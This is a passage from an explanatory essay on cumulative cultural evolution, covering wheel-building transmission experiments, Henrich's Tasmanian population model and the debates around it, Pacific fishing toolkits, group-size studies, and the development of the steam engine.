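| Nothing, so guesses evenly | 3.3 | 5 |
| Only about inertia | 5 | 7.5 |
| About both inertia and balance | 10 | 10 |

Learning about inertia would raise her score by 1.7 points in the Lille format and by 2.5 points if she had to choose a wheel. However, answering "no difference" shows that she has a false belief about balance, which would not be visible if she had to choose.

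The format could have hidden a modest rise in understanding, but probably not a large one. If people in every generation wasted a third of their answers, the measured rise would be a third smaller than the true one. The Lille results are compatible with a measured rise of at most about one point out of ten between the first person and the fifth, so the true rise could have been up to about one and a half points.

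Osiurak's team built their own wheel and ran the experiment again in 2020. They wrote two new tests of understanding, each with 24 questions and without a "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. But the team had also changed other things, including the length of the test and the material of the axle, so their result does not show that the "no difference" option had caused the flat scores in Lille.

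Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They used the same ten pairs of wheels as the Lille experiment but removed the "no difference" option. The team included Gärdenfors and Lombard, who had earlier argued that bows require advanced causal thinking.

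| | Lille | Lyon | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for fast wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum speed (metres an hour) | 154 | 230 | 210 |
| Test of understanding | 10 pairs, with "no difference" | Two tests of 24 questions, without it | 10 pairs, without it |
| Speed along the chain | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Test score along the chain | Flat | Rose | Rose slightly |

Test scores in Gothenburg rose only slightly even without the misleading option, so the option may not fully explain the Lille result.

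Högberg and colleagues think the test was the problem, because it required participants to compare two finished wheels, whereas they had practised building one. The researchers therefore also graded the theories that participants wrote, giving up to two points for inertia and two for the centre of mass. These grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. People who wrote better theories tended to have made faster wheels, but scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality. The fifth person in each chain wrote a worse theory than the fourth, perhaps because the fifth knew nobody would read it.

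They take this as evidence that participants understood the wheel. It may be, but in Gothenburg everyone except the first person in each chain had read the previous person's theory, so a participant could have passed on a correct sentence without working it out or fully understanding it. People also wrote their theories after watching their own wheels roll, so those with fast wheels may have learned what to write by watching them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better understanding made the wheels faster.

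In some chains, Högberg and colleagues also asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud, and in others they passed on each person's two best wheels instead of the last two. Neither change made a clear difference, but each condition had only six chains.

Critics of the experiment conclude that it records what people do but reveals little about how they think. Participants could arrive at a faster wheel by reasoning, copying or eliminating bad designs, and the speeds would look much the same in each case. The critics also doubt that the task resembles how people learnt to use tools in the Stone Age. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A young hunter handles wood and string for years and depends on what he shoots for food.

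### Technical reasoning as a rival explanation

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, expected understanding to matter because they think cumulative culture depends above all on technical reasoning. This is the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and apply what is learnt to new situations. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife has learnt that the tool must be harder and sharper than the thing it cuts. When the same person needs to cut a wooden board, they can imagine what various tools would do to it and choose a saw.

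Osiurak and Reynaud accept Boyd's point that nobody is clever enough to acquire alone everything needed to live in a habitat, but they add that anyone can acquire each piece of it. They think people use the same ability to make sense of what others do and to improve on it, and that teaching only speeds this up. They argue that this ability is separate from knowing what tools are for. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge, may forget what familiar tools are for but still use them fairly well if an area towards the back of the left side of the brain is intact.

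In a published reply, Derex and Boyd said they had claimed that technology can improve without people understanding it better, not that reasoning plays no part. They also thought Osiurak and Reynaud overestimated how much people can learn by looking at a finished object. The objects in experiments are simple, and participants can study them undisturbed. Participants also bring knowledge they learnt from others. Physics students remember more of a lecture by Einstein than other people do, but perhaps only because they already knew more physics.

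Derex and Boyd added that nobody has time to work out alone all the skills needed to live in the Arctic, and that children find it hard to invent even simple tools that they can easily make once shown how. Both sides can accept that the children's difficulty shows people can understand a solution that they could not find themselves. Osiurak and Reynaud could say that the children needed technical reasoning to follow the demonstration, while Derex and Boyd could say that without the demonstration the children would have had nothing to understand.

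In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) then tested whether people can fill in what they have not been shown. They ran chains in which each participant received only partial or degraded information from the person before. The system still improved over the generations, and so did participants' understanding of it. Their solutions also became more alike. Osiurak and colleagues think people reconstructed the missing parts by reasoning about how the system worked.

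This is good evidence that a design can survive poor copying, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause. If only a few designs work well and people keep whichever does best, separate chains will end up with similar designs even if nobody knows why they work. The rise in understanding favours Osiurak's explanation, though inheriting a good design may also help people understand it better.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that Osiurak and his co-authors have not made clear whether technical reasoning is ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects or a special way of thinking that evolved along with tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, she says, the experiments show only that people in Western societies today use their general reasoning to deal with tools. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others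 make or teach* reports activity in the supposed network when people watch toolmaking or lessons in it. But Heyes points out that a process can have its own place in the brain and still use general ways of thinking, so brain scans do not settle the question.

Heyes also criticises Boyd's side for deliberately saying little about what happens in the mind of someone who copies. She argues that it must explain copying in as much psychological detail as Osiurak has tried to give for reasoning. She also raises the possibility that technical reasoning is itself partly a product of culture, like reading. If so, even clear evidence that tools improve through technical reasoning would not count against the cultural niche hypothesis, because people would have inherited the reasoning from earlier generations too.

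The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Derex still holds that people can improve things they do not understand. But in *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) also suggests that a culture without limits may depend on more demanding abilities, including analogical reasoning. Applying a principle from a knife to a saw is an example of analogical reasoning, so Osiurak could agree with much of this.

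Understanding may matter most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique can keep succeeding as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual material runs out, or people need the tool for a new job, they have to know why the old version worked to adapt it. In the Lille experiment, the wheel and the track stayed the same throughout. A better test would change the slope or the axle after the fifth person and see whether chains with good theories recovered faster than chains with only good wheels.

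### One person with as much time as a whole chain

The Lille wheels got faster from one person to the next, but this does not show that a chain can do better than an individual. The fifth person had the benefit of up to 20 earlier attempts by other people. Nobody in Lille made 25 attempts alone, so we don't know whether one person with that much practice would have done as well. The puzzle-box experiment with children lacked a similar comparison until Reindl and colleagues tested children on their own.

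Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, studied this with 570 undergraduates and a different task, a computer game. Players started with six materials and combined up to four items at a time to discover tools. Some combinations eventually led to an axe, which let players cut logs for totem poles. They could then carve and paint the logs to score more points. The game recorded the recipe for each discovery. A new player could inherit the recipes but had to make the tools again before using them.

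Some people played alone for 25 minutes on each of four days. Others played once, for 25 minutes, in a chain of four or in a group of two or four, and a few played alone for 50 minutes without a break. After the first 25 minutes, scores were similar across all the conditions in which people had played alone so far. Those who returned on separate days were ahead of everyone else after 50 minutes of total playing time, and after 100 minutes they had clearly beaten both the chains and the groups of four.

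They had an advantage because they had become skilled at the game. At the start of the fourth session, they needed about 3 minutes to remake everything they had already discovered. The fourth person in a chain needed almost 9 minutes, despite having fewer things to make. Earlier players had passed on all their recipes, but not their speed or their memory of failed combinations, which are a small-scale example of tacit knowledge.

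People in groups also wasted effort by working on the same problems at the same time. In groups of two, 45 per cent of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 34 per cent in groups of four. People who played alone for 50 minutes without a break tried fewer combinations in the second half, probably because they were tired or bored.

The chains' scores rose from one person to the next, which counts as cumulative culture if the term requires only improvement over generations. But one person given the same total time did better, so the chains don't meet a stricter definition that requires a result beyond one person's reach. Many chain experiments have not included this comparison, so a rising score may show only that a fifth person with a predecessor's work does better than a first person with nothing.

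Derex and colleagues doubt that the comparison is fair, because the person who plays alone gets four times as much practice as anyone in a chain. In some other experiments, a person given as much time as a whole chain would have to work for more than ten hours. They also point out that no experiment lasts as long as a lifetime. Nobody can practise for a thousand years, and people get around this limit by passing on what they learn.

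Their defence is reasonable, but it changes what the experiments can show. Passing on knowledge was an inefficient substitute for letting the same person continue, and it is worthwhile only when that person can't continue. That is clearly the case in history, but often not in short laboratory tasks. The Lille experiment is therefore still useful for testing whether understanding has to rise along with performance, but it provides much less evidence about whether a group can make something that no individual could have made.

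### How miners may have arrived at the wheel

People probably invented the wheel between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, but nobody knows how. Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, propose that it came from copper mines in the Carpathian Mountains of eastern Europe, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. They base this on archaeology and a computer model of the forces on a cart.

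They start with loose rollers. Miners could have laid logs across a tunnel and pushed a box of ore over them. But each log comes out behind the box, and someone has to carry it round to the front, which is awkward in a narrow tunnel. If the bottom of the box has semicircular sockets for the rollers, they travel with it. The rollers then rub against the sockets, but miners could smooth and grease both surfaces, which they could not easily do to the tunnel floor.

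Grooves in the rollers would keep the grease off the ground. If the grooves widened until they met, they would leave a thin middle section with a thick disc at each end. This is a wheelset, a pair of wheels fixed to an axle that turns with them. It would have cleared small stones more easily and also made the cart easier to push. Alacoque and colleagues calculate the force needed to push it as

*P* = *μmgk* / √(1 + *μ*²(1 − *k*²))

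where *m* is the mass of the cart without its wheels, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *μ* measures the friction between axle and socket, and *k* is the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel. For a plain roller, *k* is 1. With a cart of 100 kilograms and a *μ* of 0.3, the force is about 294 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift 30 kilograms. If the axle is a tenth as thick as the wheel, the force falls to about 28 newtons.

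Making the middle of the roller even a tenth thinner would have let a miner push about 11 per cent less hard. Miners could therefore have arrived at the axle gradually by keeping whichever rollers were easiest to push, without knowing why a thin axle helps.

Wheelsets turn corners badly because the outer wheel has to travel further than the inner one, yet both must rotate at the same rate. This would have been a serious fault on a winding farm track but mattered less in a mine, where people could dig straight passages. Wheels that turned separately on the axle came perhaps 500 years later. If this account is right, miners changed their surroundings by digging tunnels to reach copper, and the tunnels then favoured each step towards the wheel. This would be an example of niche construction in which the miners need not have foreseen the result.

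Archaeologists have found more than 150 clay drinking mugs in the shape of four-wheeled wagons, which the Boleráz people of the Carpathian region made no later than 3600 BC. The wheels are fixed to the axles, some mugs have sides that look like basketwork, and none has a yoke for an animal. This design is consistent with a basket of ore that miners pushed by hand. But the mugs are only indirect evidence of mine carts, and nobody has found direct evidence of rollers in the region.

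Alacoque and colleagues also wrote a program that started with a solid roller and made hundreds of small changes to reduce the pushing force and keep the structure stiff. Two grooves appeared, deepened and spread until the roller had become a pair of wheels on an axle. This shows that a gradual route exists, but not that people could have found it blindly. The researchers had given the program the equation for the pushing force, and it used this to calculate which changes would help. The miners would have had to rely on trial and error or on their own sense of what made a cart easier to push.

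The program also began with a roller already in its sockets, so it can't explain how the sockets were added, which is the step that looks most like someone's idea. A roller can be improved by thinning it slightly, but there is no intermediate stage between a box that leaves its rollers behind and one that holds them. Alacoque and colleagues accept that the wheel's slow development included distinct inventions of this kind, and reject only the story that a lone inventor thought of the whole thing at once.

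People in Mexico also made small wheeled animal figures before Columbus arrived, but archaeologists have found no full-sized carts there from that time. One common explanation is that people there had no oxen or horses to pull carts. This can't be the whole explanation if Carpathian miners pushed their carts by hand, but those miners had heavy ore to move along straight tunnels. The Mexican figures suggest that people can know how a wheel works and still have little reason to build a cart.

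## Tasmania, the Pacific islands and the size of populations

The wheel-builders in Lille each had one predecessor to learn from, whereas people in a real society can choose among many. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the number of people to choose from limits which skills a society can keep. His main case was Tasmania, whose people had very few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumed that they were as intelligent as anyone else, and attributed their loss of skills to the rising sea that had separated them from the rest of Australia.

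People first walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, across land that now lies under the Bass Strait. The sea flooded this land between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving Tasmania about 200 kilometres from the mainland. By the eighteenth century Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, and the men hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and stones. Aboriginal people on the other side of the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

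Tasmanians stopped making some things that their ancestors had made. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old. In layers about 4,000 years old, they found one for every fifteen, and bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. Early European visitors caught many fish and offered them to Tasmanians, who refused them with disgust.

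Tasmanian stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer. If the Tasmanians had lost their general ability to make things, their stone tools should have got worse too. Henrich therefore needed to explain how simple skills could improve while difficult ones declined.

### How a skill can fade while ability stays the same

Suppose *N* people in each generation try to copy the best net-maker of the generation before. Most make worse nets than their teacher because they misremember or misunderstand some of what they saw. A typical learner falls short by an amount α. Learners also vary, by an amount β, and now and then a lucky mistake or a good experiment makes one of them better than the teacher.

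Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If the commonest level of skill is *a*, the average is *a* + 0.577β, and the best of *N* people has a skill of *a* + β(0.577 + ln *N*) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore ahead of the average by β ln *N*. When the next generation copies this person, the commonest result is α below the teacher, and the average result is α − 0.577β below. The average skill of the population thus gains β ln *N* from the choice of teacher and loses α − 0.577β through poor copying:

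change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

For a skill whose α is seven times β, gains and losses balance when ln *N* is 7 − 0.577, which makes *N* about 616. Average skill falls by about 0.72β a generation with 300 learners (ln *N* = 5.70) and rises by about 1.87β with 4,000 (ln *N* = 8.29).

At this ratio, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher, so a larger population is more likely to include such a learner. The chance is 24 per cent in a generation of 300 and 97 per cent in a generation of 4,000.

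The number of learners needed also rises steeply as a skill becomes harder to copy:

| α divided by β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He left out children and assumed that men and women practised different skills, which gave 1,000 learners for any one skill, or 800 without older people. On these figures, Tasmanians could have kept a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8. Before the sea rose, they belonged to a much larger network and could have kept both.

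The equation also explains why a lost skill might not return. Someone may reinvent a good fish-hook, but if each later generation makes slightly worse ones, the skill will disappear before archaeologists have much chance of finding evidence of it. The Polar Inuit, by contrast, lost the kayak suddenly, when the people who could make it died.

### The assumptions behind the equation

The anthropologist Dwight Read called the model's values for α and β unrealistic. Henrich replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) with an imaginary archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 on the exam trains 1,000 novices, and a typical novice then scores about 30. Here α is 120 and β is 20. According to the equation, the best pupil would score about 180 on average and make a better grandmaster than the last. In a class of 10, the best would score about 88, and the school would decline.

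The example also helps to explain Read's doubts, because one pupil in the class has to score six times as much as a typical classmate. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson later repeated the objection that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports a related suspicion, that the result may depend on using a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has thinner tails.

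The numbers depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the archers' scores had the same average and spread but followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 would score only about 125. The school would need roughly 50,000 pupils to maintain its standard, compared with about 230 under Henrich's assumption. Larger schools would still do better than smaller ones, so his general point holds. But nobody can use the equation to calculate how many people it takes to sustain the skill of making fishing nets without measuring how well people learn it. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would run experiments to measure this kind of learning.

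Read also objected that learners cannot all find and copy the best person in the population. Henrich answered that he had made this assumption to be cautious, since a society whose learners choose worse teachers will lose skills more easily. He was right about the risk of loss, but if people take little account of skill when they choose a teacher, a large population has less of an advantage over a small one. The assumption is therefore not cautious about how much population size matters.

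In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reported simulations in which population size made no difference to skill when children copied only their parents or when people copied whatever was most common. They cited studies in which people in small societies had learnt mainly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people often learn from their parents first and later turn to someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, told interviewers that they had learnt most skills from a parent, but Aka boys also learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. Henrich's original article had allowed for such a mixture. In his equation, learning from parents slows the change in skill but leaves the break-even number the same, provided that some people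 still copy the best.

The ethnographic evidence makes this mixture plausible. It doesn't show that a learner on one side of Tasmania could have found the best net-maker on the other, although hunting with dogs did spread quickly across the island after Europeans arrived.

Another objection from Vaesen and colleagues is that Henrich's equation treats α as fixed, although people can practise more. They can also keep using a tool that they make less well than their grandparents did. If a village's nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, and there are fewer people to feed, the villagers have no obvious reason to switch to hand lines. The equation describes only the fall in skill, which does not automatically lead to a simpler toolkit.

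### What the Tasmanians lost

The archaeological objection is more damaging to Henrich's main example. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make. People broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make, after they gave up bone points. A process that removes the most difficult skills first should not have removed bone-point making and left these others.

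Henrich's list of missing technologies is much longer, but he said Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" them. If mainland Australians acquired some of these technologies only after the sea rose, Tasmanians did not lose them. Even the evidence about fish is uncertain, since Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replied that people kept leaving seal bones at these sites long after the fish bones had disappeared. He added that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never fished.

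Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up technologies for good reasons. Grease and ochre may have kept out the cold better than clothing, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich compared them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place and also ate seals, shellfish and birds. The Fuegians fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, so such technologies were evidently still useful in cold, wet weather.

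But there were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had dealings with the larger groups to their north. Isolation reduces the number of people a learner can copy, as Henrich's equation requires, and it also stops inventions from arriving from elsewhere. These two effects are hard to separate here. The second could explain why Tasmanians had no boomerangs even if they copied one another perfectly.

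The timing also fits the equation poorly. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8, average skill would fall by about half of β in each generation. Within about 400 years, the loss would equal the gap between a teacher and a typical pupil. Yet Tasmanians made bone tools for at least 6,000 years after the sea had isolated them. The decline could have been this slow if the population was only slightly too small to maintain the skill, but that would be a coincidence.

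Like the Tasmanians, the people of the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, seem to have lost something useful. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that they no longer made the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. They used bamboo catamarans that were no good for fishing and too flimsy to reach other island groups. They had timber, and islanders have obvious uses for a good canoe, so it is hard to believe that they had stopped wanting one. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to favour any particular model.

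Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. They may be right, but Tasmania can no longer serve as the theory's clearest example.

Europeans had long used the Tasmanian toolkit as evidence of inferior minds. In a lecture published by AIATSIS (1978), Australia's institute for Indigenous studies, the archaeologist Rhys Jones quoted the colonist William Charles Wentworth, who in 1819 called Tasmanians even more "barbarous and uncivilised" than mainland Aboriginal people. Such beliefs helped colonists justify taking the island, and by the mid-1830s they had killed most of its people or removed them from their land. Scientists collected the remains of the dead as specimens of a primitive race. Truganini, whom Europeans wrongly called the last Tasmanian, had feared that her remains would be displayed and asked for a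 proper burial, but the Tasmanian Museum displayed her skeleton until 1947. The belief that her people had died out made it easier for governments to ignore the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose descendants live on the island today.

Jones wrote in 1977 of a "slow strangulation of the mind" on the island. Henrich rejected that description. In his model, Tasmanians and mainlanders learn in the same way and differ only in how many people they can learn from.

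### Fishing tools in the Pacific

A single island can't show whether population size matters in general. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd therefore compared ten Pacific island societies as they were around the time of early European contact. Oceania suited the question because the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to which population. They counted the kinds of tool each society used to get food from the sea, and the working parts in each. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

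The smallest society, Malekula, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of fishing tool. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds, with about twice as many parts per tool. Across the ten societies, the correlation between the logarithms of population and number of kinds of tool was 0.8. A society with ten times as many people had nearly twice as many kinds of tool. Hawaii was far larger than the others, but the correlation is still about 0.7 without it. Societies in frequent contact with other islands also tended to have more kinds of tool than their own populations would predict, as we would expect if people learn from visitors.

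Ten societies are a small sample, and large islands differ from small ones in other ways. They may have more kinds of coast to fish, and enough people for some to specialise. A full-time fisherman practises more than someone who also farms, so his tools could be better even if nobody copied the best fisherman. Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes the result altogether.

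The main rival explanation is environmental risk. Where the food supply is unreliable, a failed hunt can be fatal, so people have more reason to make specialised tools that seldom fail, such as the Inuit seal harpoon. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study in which Mark Collard and his colleagues found that North American hunter-gatherers had richer toolkits in riskier environments.

Collard and his colleagues got the opposite result for people who farmed or kept animals. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, they compared 40 such groups. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of kinds of tool and 39 per cent in the total number of parts. Risk had no clear effect once they allowed for population. Farmers can store food and create their own growing conditions, so the local climate may affect their tools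 less than it affects hunters' tools.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two supported population size (Kline and Boyd's and the one on food producers) and six did not. Four of the six found an effect of risk alone, and Collard and his co-workers carried out all four, so the six were not wholly independent. Henrich and colleagues objected that these studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. Hunter-gatherers often have contacts far outside their own group, so a band of 200 may learn from thousands of people.

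That is a good reason not to treat the negative results as a refutation. But the study of food producers also used group sizes, so the same objection weakens one of the two positive results. The Pacific study is better evidence for Henrich because Kline and Boyd accounted for contact between islands.

Henrich also tried to allow for climate. For each of a sample of foraging peoples, he took the most complicated tool in each of four categories and added up the parts. A measure of the warmth of the climate accounted for half of the variation, with more parts in colder places. He then looked for peoples whose tools were simpler than their climate predicted:

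| People | Parts predicted from climate | Actual parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 27.4 | 7 |
| Tiwi, on islands off northern Australia | 14.6 | 6 |
| Yahgan, in Tierra del Fuego | 35 | 23 |

All three lived on islands and had little or no contact with large populations. The Tiwi apparently believed the mainland was the land of the dead. The people of Groote Eylandt lived in the same climate as the Tiwi but visited the mainland, and their tools had about as many parts as Henrich expected.

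The pattern fits his theory, but he explained the individual cases after seeing the results. The Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, had more complicated tools than expected for their climate, and he suggested that they had learnt from mainland Asia. His evidence was a few mentions of the islanders by medieval travellers and in Chinese and Japanese writings, and he admitted that it was weak. A researcher who decides which islands had enough contact after seeing their tools can explain almost any toolkit. To test the theory, someone would have to measure contact first and then predict the tools.

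In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a version of Henrich's model to the Stone Age to explain why ornaments, art and more complicated tools appeared at different times in different regions. They argued that a region needed a dense enough population for these things to appear. Vaesen and colleagues replied that, according to newer genetic estimates, Africa's population shrank between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when such things were appearing there. Estimates of ancient populations change with the genetic data and methods, so they cannot yet strongly support either side.

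### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues showed people how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then had them play in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After each attempt, players could look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups were more likely to keep both techniques and to improve them. *Complexity and technological evolution* cautions that the experiment tests whether a group can maintain a complex technology, not whether it can develop a more complex one.

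The following year Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues compared people who learnt from one predecessor with people who learnt from five. In one experiment, each generation tried to recreate a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then left instructions for the next. After ten generations, even the least skilled person who had learnt from five predecessors did better than the most skilled person who had learnt from one. In the second experiment, the first generation learnt to tie a difficult set of climbing knots from an expert. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had only one predecessor to watch.

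Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, however, reported in 2010 that larger groups did no better than smaller ones. Henrich and colleagues think the task was too easy. This is possible, but in Henrich's equation extra learners speed up improvement in easy skills too. An easy task would hide the advantage of larger groups only if people's results hardly varied, or if everyone soon came close to the best possible result.

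Nicolas Fay and his colleagues found that larger groups could do worse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants built paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person had a single predecessor, and even then they improved no more than those of people practising alone. Participants who saw more planes had better ones to copy but did not copy them selectively. Fay and his colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded participants' memories.

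In Henrich's model, learners always recognise the best example and concentrate on it. The paper-plane experiment shows what can happen when learners fail to do this. It may exaggerate the problem, because participants have only a few minutes to study four planes, while a village apprentice has years to find out whose nets hold.

How people are connected also matters. In 2016 Derex and Boyd found that groups made better discoveries in a computer game when they were split into smaller subgroups that met occasionally than when everyone could always see everyone else's work. In the fully connected groups, people soon copied the same promising solution and stopped exploring others. The separate subgroups developed different solutions, which they could later combine. Henrich's equation leaves this out because it models only one skill, so there is nothing to combine.

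### The collective brain

In 2016 Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the argument from keeping skills to inventing things in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*. They compared a society to a brain, with people as the neurons. They argued that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, and that an inventor is someone who happened to come across the right ideas and combined them. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population.

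Muthukrishna and Henrich named three things that affect how fast a society innovates: how many people it has and how well connected they are; how accurately they learn from one another; and how willing they are to depart from what they learnt. Increases in these correspond roughly to a larger *N*, a smaller α and a larger β in the earlier equation.

Better teaching can therefore make up for a small population. If written instructions reduced α from seven times β to six times, the number of learners needed would fall from 616 to 227, so a small literate society might keep a skill that a larger one without writing would lose.

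The theory explains why many people came close to the idea of natural selection in the same century better than it explains why Darwin and Wallace reached it. Thousands of others had also read Malthus. Muthukrishna and Henrich can reply that few of those readers had spent years comparing animals on different islands, but that is also compatible with the view that Darwin and Wallace reasoned unusually well.

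Cities provide some evidence that connected people invent more. On figures that Luís Bettencourt and colleagues published in 2007, an American city twice the size of another produces about 2.4 times as many new patents, or about 20 per cent more per person. But inventive people also move to big cities, which have more laboratories and more firms willing to pay for a patent, so the number of people they can talk to explains only part of the difference.

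## The steam engine and radio

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that most inventions come from accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. This account fits the steam engine better than radio. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before anyone could explain what limited their efficiency. Radio began with equations that James Clerk Maxwell published in the 1860s, which described electric and magnetic disturbances travelling as waves. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves about twenty years later. If reasoning alone can produce a technology, radio should be one of the best examples.

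### From air pressure to a working engine

In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a bowl. The mercury fell until it stood about 76 centimetres high, and he concluded that the weight of the air on the mercury in the bowl was holding it up. This meant that the atmosphere would press on an emptied container with a force of about ten tonnes per square metre. Steam offered a way to empty one, because it shrinks to less than a thousandth of its volume when it condenses.

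Denis Papin, who had worked for the scientists Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, published a design based on this in 1690. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how it worked. Papin heated a little water in a tube under a piston. The steam raised the piston, a catch held it at the top, and the steam condensed as the tube cooled. When he released the catch, the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which lifted a weight over a pulley. The device could not repeat the stroke by itself, so it had no practical use.

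Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built the first successful engine in 1712 with the plumber John Calley. He made the steam in a separate boiler and hung the piston from one end of a rocking beam and a mine's pump rods from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, raising the rods.

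Nobody knows how much of the science Newcomen had learnt. The lecturer John Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that Newcomen and Calley did not understand the principles and had succeeded by luck. According to Mårten Triewald, a Swede who built such engines in England, the jet of cold water began as a leak through a badly soldered patch in the cylinder. But a leak could help only someone who had already built most of an engine. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) emphasises another part of Desaguliers's account, that Newcomen could not make good pump valves until metalworkers near Birmingham helped him.

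Builders also had to learn how large to make each part. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table in the *Ladies' Diary* of the cylinder size needed to pump a given amount of water from a given depth. Triewald had built several engines in England before he put one up at a Swedish mine in 1728. Its cylinder was 36 inches across, larger than almost any before it. The parts were badly proportioned and kept breaking, and the mine dismantled the engine in 1734.

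The engineer John Smeaton improved the steam engine's proportions by experiment. In 1769 he surveyed the engines around Newcastle, then built one at his house and changed one part at a time. Engineers came to measure fuel efficiency by an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. The engines in Smeaton's survey averaged 5.59 million, which by Nuvolari's rule of thumb means they turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work. An engine he built in 1772 reached 9.45 million. Smeaton had no adequate theory of heat, but he had learned what changing each part did, which is a form of causal understanding.

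### Watt's condenser

James Watt made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, where he repaired a model of a Newcomen engine and wondered why it used so much steam. He found that the cylinder needed to be hot when steam entered, or the steam would condense on the metal before filling the cylinder. But it needed to be cold when the steam condensed, because water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls, and in a hot cylinder the new vapour would push back against the piston.

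At 80 °C, the vapour pressure of water is nearly half of atmospheric pressure, so a cylinder that cooled only to 80 °C would lose nearly half its force. At 40 °C, the vapour pressure is only about 7 per cent of an atmosphere, but the next charge of steam would then have to reheat the metal from that lower temperature.

Watt first tried smaller remedies, including a wooden cylinder. In 1765 he had the idea of condensing the steam in a second vessel. A valve connected the cylinder to this condenser, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. When the valve opened, steam rushed into the condenser and turned to water, leaving a vacuum. A pump removed the water and any air. Watt's pumping engines had a duty of about 18 million at first and 26 million later, the latter nearly three times that of Smeaton's best engine.

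Watt's reasoning was an excellent example of the causal thinking Pinker emphasises, but it also relied on other people's discoveries. William Cullen, a chemist at Glasgow, had published the observation about boiling at low pressure in 1756, and Watt knew of it and experimented further.

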